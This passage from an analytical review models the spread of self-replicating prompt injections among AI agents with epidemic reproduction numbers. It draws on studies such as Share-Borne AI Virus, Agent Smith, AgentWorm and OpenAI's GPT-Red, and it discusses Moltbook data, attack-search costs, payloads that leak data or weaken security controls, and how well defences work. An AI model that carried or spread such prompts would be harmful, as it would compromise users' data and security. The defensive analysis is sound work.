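which gives 1.25 here. With more than two models, a computer can find the same number by repeating the multiplication from the example until the growth factor settles.

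Tests in which every agent runs the same model can't complete this table, because they don't measure transmission from A to B or from B to A. If all agents ran A, each carrier would have eight contacts on A and R0 would be 2.4. If all ran B, R0 would be 0.2. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used one model throughout each run, so its results are limited to same-model transmission.

In the example, replacing agents that use A with agents that use B brings R0 down to 1 once B makes up about 61% of the population. This assumes the two kinds mix freely. If every company runs a single model and each company's agents talk only to one another, R0 is still 2.4 inside a company that uses A, even if most agents elsewhere use B.

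The rows and columns can also represent things other than models. In *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes*, Caiza, Qin and Paré (2026) study diseases that spread both between people and through infrastructure such as water systems. They identify a condition under which a two-by-two table for people and infrastructure gives R0 for the whole network. Shared files could be treated as the infrastructure, since assistants contaminate files, which in turn infect assistants.

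When files carry the prompt between assistants, R0 depends on what counts as a generation. Suppose that an assistant writes five contaminated files and each one infects one other assistant. R0 is 5 if a generation runs from one assistant to the next. In a table with assistants and files as the two types, the largest eigenvalue is √5, or about 2.2, because the step from an assistant to a file counts as a generation of its own. The two numbers cross 1 at the same point, but they can't be compared directly. Someone who mistook 2.2 for the assistant-to-assistant figure would think that preventing 55% of file infections was enough to bring R0 down to 1, when it would take 80%.

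### The mixed population in Agent Smith

Gu and colleagues ran one of the few tests with more than one model. Half of their 256 agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, another small model that reads images. By the end of the test, the image had infected almost all the agents in both groups.

The researchers had built the image against both models. The test therefore shows that one image can work on two models the attacker knows, which helps the attacker in a mixed population. It doesn't show how the image would spread to a model it wasn't built against. Testing that would require building the image against LLaVA-1.5 alone and then measuring transmission to and from agents on InstructBLIP.

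Even then, the pair chats would be an easy test of transmission, because all agents used the same type of retrieval program whichever language model they ran. An agent could pass the image on even if its model ignored the image's instructions, so the choice of model probably affected alpha more than T. Differences between models would matter much more with a text prompt that the model itself has to reproduce.

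The published curves also group agents by their own model, not by the model of the agent that infected them, so we can't use them to fill in the four cells. Since nearly every agent ended up infected, the final shares would be similar across a wide range of cell values.

### Evidence that the network made little difference

Some results suggest that contact patterns may matter less than these calculations imply. In the smaller settings of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants with the heaviest workload received almost four times as many files from others as those with the lightest, but the share infected varied little between workload levels.

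This is weak evidence about hubs. The busier settings also had more people and more time steps, so the extra contacts came with a larger group to infect. The workload level also gives only the average number of contacts, not how unevenly the assistants shared them.

Small groups would tend to hide an effect of unevenness anyway. In a group of 12, no agent can have more than 11 contacts. If ten agents have three contacts each and two have nine, a newly infected agent has an average of 4.25 contacts besides the one that infected it, compared with 3 in an even network with the same mean. This unevenness raises R0 by a factor of 1.4, compared with more than nine in the 1,000-agent example. In a small group where almost all agents are within two or three hops of each other, the prompt can also reach poorly connected agents by several routes.

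The outcome measure makes the effect even harder to see. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the prompt's goal reached nearly every assistant, so the outcome varied too little to show whether any feature of the network mattered. The share infected is also a poor substitute for R0, since in the uneven example above R0 was well over 1 while the outbreak reached only 8% of agents. A better test would compare early infections per carrier in large networks with the same average number of contacts but different numbers of hubs.

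The study's 30-assistant runs, in which the most widely read assistants infected the most others, give some reason to expect a difference. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the lowest transmission, some assistants at the edge of the contact network stayed uninfected in all three settings, while almost none did with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This fits the general pattern in which a highly infectious prompt spreads everywhere regardless of the network, while a less infectious one depends on well-connected agents. Twelve runs are too few to establish this pattern, however, and some of Luna's assistants also stayed uninfected because they resisted the prompt.

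### What counts from Moltbook measure

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seems a natural source of real data. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) analysed 19,802 posts from the site's first three days and found that 506 of them (2.6%) contained embedded instructions aimed at agents that read them.

The figure of 506 is the number of attempts. To calculate T, we would need to know how many agents read each post and how many then passed it on, and the researchers counted neither. The most active account had 60 such posts, 59 of them duplicates. It asked readers to upvote posts and follow accounts, so an agent that obeyed would not have produced a new copy. Riegler and Gautam describe the manipulation techniques on the site as effective, but that can't be established from a count of attempts.

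Repeated text is also poor evidence of transmission on a site like this. The Decoder reports that researchers found anyone who runs an OpenClaw agent can order it to publish an exact text and can schedule the posts. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler said people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave this way. A hundred identical posts could therefore come from one owner with a hundred accounts. A post counts as a transmission only if the agent that published it had read an earlier copy and its owner had not told it to publish the text.

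A larger sample doesn't solve this. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found injections in 13,799 of 137,014 items, or about 10%. He gives a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample and attributes the difference to one very active account. But the earlier sample had 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, or 8.8%, so by these counts the rate rose slightly. Whichever figure is right, one account can apparently change the total a lot, and the rate of injections per item doesn't measure how many readers became carriers.

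The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could spread through the whole ecosystem and cites the 506 attempts as early evidence of the risk. The count supports the claim that people try to inject instructions into other people's agents, but it doesn't measure whether those injections spread, so it is as compatible with an R0 of zero as with an R0 of 5.

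### Contact data from Moltbook

Moltbook offers some information about contacts. Riegler and Gautam built a network from its comments, linking each commenter to the post's author. Activity was uneven. Of the 2,812 comments by 363 agents in their sample, the seven spam accounts they list wrote 1,123, or 40%. Attention was uneven too, as one post had 20,138 comments, about 9% of the total the site reported.

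Putting these comment counts into the formula for a fixed network would be a mistake. A newly infected agent would then have at least 90 remaining contacts on average, compared with about 7 if all commenters were equally active. One of the seven accounts posted the same comment 65 times, and those comments may have reached far fewer than 65 different agents. Comment counts also measure how much an account writes, not how much it reads, and an account that posts spam without reading anything can't catch a prompt from other agents.

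The sample also includes few comments, which are where agents respond to one another. It covers nearly half of the posts on the site but only about 1% of the 232,813 comments, so an infection that spread through replies could have gone unnoticed.

Choosing a population is just as difficult. The site reported about 1.5 million agents, of which 8,827 wrote posts in the sample. Riegler and Gautam suggest that the rest could be a dormant network that prompt injection could activate. That depends on how many accounts belong to agents that regularly read the site, which nobody has reported. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people had set up the agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Agents with the same owner may well share a model, settings and instructions, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent members of a well-mixed population.

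### OpenAI's report on self-replicating injections

The prompts that emerged during OpenAI's training are more relevant here because they did copy themselves. OpenAI described them in *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* (September 2026). According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, they copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, and spread over several hops in Slack, but all of this happened through simulated tool calls.

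This is evidence that a training process that searches for successful attacks can produce the first copy of a self-replicating prompt, without anyone designing it by hand. But several hops in a simulation could occur with an R0 above or below 1. Estimating R0 would require knowing how many contacts each carrier had and how many of those contacts led to new carriers.

The report also can't show how common such prompts are. OpenAI gave a similar caution when it published six accounts of other kinds of misbehaviour on 16 September 2026, saying that they described individual cases and did not indicate frequency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

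So neither Moltbook nor OpenAI's training provides an observed transmission from one deployed agent to another with a known source and recipient. Such transmissions may still have happened. The Moltbook studies looked for suspicious text, so they would have missed an agent that stored a prompt and passed it on in a private message.

### The logs a deployment would need

An organisation that runs its own agents could do much better than outside researchers, provided it keeps the right records.

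| Record | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Sender, reader and time of every message and file access | Number of different contacts, their direction and their order |
| Text that entered each model's context | Whether an agent actually read what it received |
| Dated copies of each agent's memory | When an agent became a carrier and when it stopped being one |
| Version history of shared files | Which versions carried the prompt and how long they stayed in use |
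| Model, settings and owner of each agent | Rows and columns of the who-infects-whom table |
| Deletions, resets and drafts that users changed | Recovery, and transmissions that people prevented |

The organisation can calculate the contact part of R0 before any infection occurs. For each period when an agent could have been infectious, it counts the agents whose text that agent read and the different agents that later read what it wrote. It then multiplies the two counts for each agent, averages the products and divides by the mean number of contacts to get the number of contacts a newly infected agent would have. If two agents read each other's text, the count of readers should leave out the one that passed on the prompt.

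The period covered by the logs has to match the infectious period. If agents lose a prompt after five days, a month of logs would include contacts that no carrier could have used, and the products would enlarge the error. If nothing removes the prompt, the result depends on how long the organisation expects an infection to go unnoticed, so the organisation should report results for several periods.

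T still has to be measured in closed tests with the deployment's own models and memory settings. Three models require nine values, one for each combination of carrier and recipient, although an organisation could start with the pairs that exchange the most text. Its logs will usually cover only its own systems, while agents that deal with customers and suppliers may have most of their contacts outside them. The logs are therefore likely to undercount contacts for the agents that could bring a prompt into the organisation or pass it on to others.

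## Allowing for changes in models, attacks and defences

Even an organisation that measures T on its own agents has to keep measuring it, because each value applies to one version of a model, one prompt and one set of settings. A developer can replace a hosted model for all its users on the same day, and the update can make every carrier on that model ignore the prompt. A new version of the prompt can then make them all susceptible again. Human populations seldom change this abruptly, because infection and vaccination make people immune one at a time.

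Suppose a hypothetical outbreak has an R0 of 1.66 and a generation interval of ten days, and an update halves T after 30 days. By then, one carrier has led to a generation of about 4.6 new carriers. Each later generation is 0.83 times as large as the one before, so it takes about 80 more days for the generations to shrink back to one carrier. Applying the original R0 to all 110 days would have predicted a generation of about 260.

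Models with the same name can also behave differently. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the same prompt spread differently depending on which company hosted DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Operators' settings also affect spread. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested platforms whose agents wake on a schedule, and found that the interval between turns was the main limit on how fast a prompt spread. If an operator halves that interval but still takes as many days to clean an infected agent, each infected agent gets twice as many turns, and R0 could double if the extra messages reach new agents.

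### How much effort went into finding the prompt

*Share-Borne AI Virus* searched for a separate prompt for each model, stopping once a prompt reached a second hop in more than half of its practice runs. The table shows how many runs this took and what the calls to the tested model cost. The last two columns compare all the prompts tried during the search with the one it kept.

| Model | Runs in the search | Cost of model calls | Search runs that reached a second hop | Final test runs that reached a second hop |
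|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $1.71 | 92% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33 | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89 | 40% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $199 | 13% | 57% |
| Grok 4.6 | 571, stopped for cost | $59 | 13% | Not tested |

For the first two models, the average attempt did about as well as the final prompt, so selection made little difference. For Luna, the final prompt reached a second hop more than four times as often as the average attempt. The practice and test settings differed, so these comparisons are approximate, but the published results for Luna clearly come from an unusually successful prompt. The final tests used new settings and new goals, so lucky practice runs did not inflate the results.

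The stopping rule also affects how to interpret Luna's 57%. A search that ends soon after a prompt passes 50% will tend to produce a result not far above 50%, whatever the model. A longer search might have found a prompt that spread further, and a search of 571 runs would have found one that reached a second hop about 10% of the time. The number of runs may be a better measure of Luna's resistance than the final success rate.

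Grok 4.6 was slightly ahead of Luna at the same point, with about 20% of recent runs reaching a second hop. Luna's rate then stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 runs before it rose. The researchers expect a longer search to succeed against Grok too, but did not test this, so the study gives no value of T for Grok.

A selected prompt is the right choice for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, especially since $199 is a small sum, although that figure excludes the cost of the search program and the researchers' time. It is not suitable for estimating whether a newly found suspicious email will spread, because most such emails have not gone through 4,002 trial runs.

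### How the goal changes the result

Most goals in the study's main tests were harmless preferences or false beliefs. The researchers also ran the same 36 settings with security-critical goals, such as weakening a security control or leaking sensitive data, and left the rest of each prompt unchanged.

| Model | Reached a fourth hop, mixed goals | Reached a fourth hop, security-critical goals | Assistants fully infected, mixed goals | Assistants fully infected, security-critical goals |
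|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% | 8% | 32% | 22% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 44% | 11% | 37% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 19% | 73% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 39% | 71% | 89% |

Chains became shorter for every model. The security-critical tests used only one run per setting, so Luna's 8% is about three runs out of 36, and the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 22%.

The paper's figures show that full infection rose for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the paper states that every measure fell or stayed the same. Slightly fewer of these models' assistants kept the goal, but nearly all that did also kept the instructions for passing it on. If early carriers infect most of the group directly, chains can be shorter even though there are more carriers, so a fall in chain length is not enough to show that T fell.

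The evidence for Luna is more consistent. The share of runs in which the original file infected anyone fell by 30%, from 80% to 56%. If T also fell by 30%, Luna's early reproduction number would drop from 1.32 to 0.92. The chance of infection per read probably fell by more, because several assistants could read the file and only one had to adopt the goal for the run to count. An estimate based on harmless goals could therefore predict an outbreak when a harmful version of the prompt would die out.

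Zhang and colleagues conclude that AgentWorm's success does not depend on its payload, but some of their results vary widely between payloads. When an infected agent sent the prompt directly to an agent running GLM-5, the success rate was 62% with one payload and 16% with another. Part of this difference may come from agents that refused to run the payload but still spread the prompt.

### Defences as changes in T

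If R0 is 1.66, T has to fall by 1 − 1/1.66, or about 40%, to bring R0 down to 1. Shortening the infectious period by 40%, for example by cleaning agents after six days instead of ten, would have the same effect. The required cut ranges from 17% to 52% across the rough interval of 1.2 to 2.1 for R0. If the true R0 is 2.5, as the adjustment for readers that were already infected suggests, the required cut is 60%.

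Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written security instructions, based on advice in the OpenClaw community, and two of the platform's built-in controls. The next table applies the reductions they measured to an R0 of 1.66. This only illustrates the arithmetic, because the 1.66 comes from assistants that share files and the reductions come from agents that exchange messages.

| Defence | Measured change | Cut | R0 if every agent uses it | Share of agents that must use it to bring R0 to 1 |
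|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice to be careful | Success rate 65% → 55% | 15% | 1.40 | Not possible |
| Rule to treat outside text as data, not instructions | Success rate 65% → 53% | 18% | 1.35 | Not possible |
| Explicit rule against changing configuration files on others' instructions | Success rate 65% → 37% | 43% | 0.94 | 92% |
| Limits on commands | Agents passing it on 76% → 70% | 8% | 1.53 | Not possible |
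| Sandbox | Both rates to 0% | 100% | 0 | 40% |

The limits on commands barely lower R0, although they brought the success rate to zero. The researchers published only the success rate for the written instructions. If the instructions stopped some payloads without stopping transmission, they reduced T by less than the table shows.

The R0 estimate of 0.94 is also too close to 1 to be reassuring. It is based on 180 trials with the strictest instructions, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.1. An attacker could also choose the most effective route. For add-on packages from a community marketplace, the strictest instructions lowered the success rate from 81% to 50%, a cut of 38%, which would leave R0 at 1.02. Stricter instructions did not always lower the success rate for these packages, which was 65% with general advice but 75% with the second level of instructions.

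Some settings shorten the infectious period instead. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging on one platform, an infected agent kept the prompt but could not pass it on, so T was zero for that route. When they switched off file writing, agents could pass on the prompt but not store it permanently, so the infectious period could not last longer than the session. They report only whether each step was possible, not how often it happened, so we can't calculate R0 for either setting.

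Another option is to check what an agent writes to memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an existing classifier to check saved memories for prompt injection (instructions planted by a third party in text that an agent reads). The classifier flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 harmless memories that contained instructions, such as a user's own rules. Asking it whether the instructions seemed to come from somebody other than the user reduced these false alarms to four, and it still caught every memory from the main prompt.

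If all 104 were independent, this result would put the miss rate below about 3% at 95% confidence and the cut in T above 97%. But all 104 came from versions of a single prompt, which nobody had adapted to avoid the check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two other classifiers on emails that falsely claimed to have the user's authorisation. The classifiers saw only the emails, which don't show what the user had authorised, and did about as well as guessing.

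### When only some agents have the defence

Suppose that a share a of agents uses a defence that cuts their chance of becoming infectious carriers by a proportion e. If the population is well mixed, R0 becomes

**R0 × (1 − a × e)**

With an R0 of 1.66, a × e has to be at least 40%. A sandbox that blocks every infection achieves this if 40% of agents use it, while 92% of agents would need to use the strictest written instructions.

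Partial adoption also helps agents without the defence, because fewer of their contacts are carriers. If 20% of agents use a perfect sandbox, R0 falls from 1.66 to 1.33. In the SIS model, the long-run share of carriers among unprotected agents falls from 40% to 25%. As with mixed models, the benefit disappears if unprotected agents have contact only with one another.

Protecting the agents with the most contacts can achieve the same result with much less adoption. In the earlier example network, where 50 hubs with 60 contacts each brought R0 to 1.8, protecting any 23 of the hubs, or 2.3% of all agents, would bring it just below 1. With random adoption, about 45% of agents would need protection. The file-sharing study similarly recommends screening the most widely shared files first.

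Actual adoption of the sandbox appears to be very low. Zhang and colleagues examined public OpenClaw configuration files in April 2026, and none of the 36 user backups or 14 active deployments had it switched on. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, but if 40% of installations used the sandbox, the chance of finding none among 50 would be negligible. If a future version switched the sandbox on by default, adoption could rise from almost zero to nearly 100% in one release, and any R0 measured before that would be obsolete.

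### Whether developers' prompt-injection figures can serve as T

Developers publish prompt-injection results for their own models, sometimes in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a company post from July, describes an automated attacker of the same name that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections. On several tests of attacks through web browsing and developer tools, it resisted more than 97%.

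Neither failure rate measures T, because most injections contain no instruction to store a copy or pass it on. If T did equal these rates, R0 would exceed 1 only if a carrier had more than 2,000 clean contacts in the first case, and more than 33 in the second.

The failure rate isn't always an upper limit on how often an injection spreads, because an injection can spread even when the model ignores it. An assistant can quote an email in its reply without obeying it, and in the *Agent Smith* pair chats the software passed on the image whatever the model wrote. The 0.05% also covers only attacks from the attacker that OpenAI had used to train the model, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

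In the file-sharing tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same series, had a T of roughly 0.3 per read of a file from an infected assistant, about 600 times the 0.05% failure rate in the developer's test. The two figures come from different models and tasks, and the prompt used on Luna was found through a long search. The comparison still shows that a very low failure rate in a developer's test doesn't rule out an R0 above 1 for a related model.

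Cross-platform tests come closer to measuring T, because they follow the prompt into a second agent. Zha and Wang report three-hop chains that crossed between agent platforms, and 100% compliance from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are now old, and the results do not include the number of trials. If there were only three, a T as low as 37% would produce three successes about one time in 20.

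Zhang and colleagues do give trial numbers for their test on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform. The platform's security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same model and a similar route on OpenClaw. Agents passed on the prompt in 78% of trials, compared with 97% on OpenClaw. The 78% is a reasonable estimate of T per encounter for this platform and model, but only for the adapted attack.

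### Newer models against adaptive attackers

There is good evidence that newer models resist older attacks. According to OpenAI, one class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now also trains its models against self-replicating prompts. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found these prompts in June while training GPT-5.6, and that they worked on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI plans to train future models against self-replication, as *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) also notes. Any T measured for the known examples is therefore likely to be too high for the next generation of models.

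The same OpenAI post also contains evidence for the opposite view. OpenAI had trained its models from GPT-5.3 onward against earlier versions of GPT-Red, but the finished version could still break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. The measured success rate also depended heavily on the attacker. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report an even larger gap for an email assistant, where fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time and attacks tailored to the assistant's situation succeeded 96.7% of the time.

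Training against injections can even make an assistant easier to mislead. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, users asked only for a summary, but some emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama 3.3 sent an email in 54% of these cases, while a version trained to resist injections did so in 88%.

Despite these results, T may not return to its old value when attackers adapt. An attacker can adjust an attack in response to one assistant's behaviour, but a self-replicating prompt usually has to work on many assistants without further changes. The 96.7% is therefore a better estimate of an attacker's chance of causing the first infection than of the chance of transmission at each later contact. This difference is smaller if carriers rephrase their requests, as in AgentWorm, or if the attacker runs a service that inserts the prompt and can update it during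 an outbreak.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests, because an agent often can't check whether a claim is true. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that the company thinks some attacks on AI browsers will likely persist. In its advice on designing agents, OpenAI expects them to be misled sometimes and recommends limiting what they can do.

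A defence can stop an outbreak without stopping every attack. If a carrier contacts 20 clean agents while infectious, R0 is below 1 whenever T is below 5%. A defence that fails 4% of the time could therefore prevent a lasting outbreak, although it would be a poor way to protect a bank account. Limiting contacts and shortening the infectious period raise the value of T at which R0 reaches 1, and both keep working when an attacker finds better wording.

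The evidence that T decreases for existing prompts is much stronger than the evidence that it decreases for the best prompt an attacker could find. The best evidence for the latter is that the search cost over 100 times more for Luna than for GPT-OSS-120B. The higher cost probably deters casual attackers more than well-funded ones.

Measuring both would require two tests after every major update. The first would run the old prompt on the new model to show what would happen to an outbreak already under way. The second would repeat the search with the same budget to show what a new attack could achieve. Each result should include the date, model version, host, settings, goal and number of search runs. If the old prompt's T falls from 0.3 to 0.01 but the new search finds a prompt with a T of 0.25, the update has nearly stopped the old prompt but lowered R0 for a new attack by only about a sixth.
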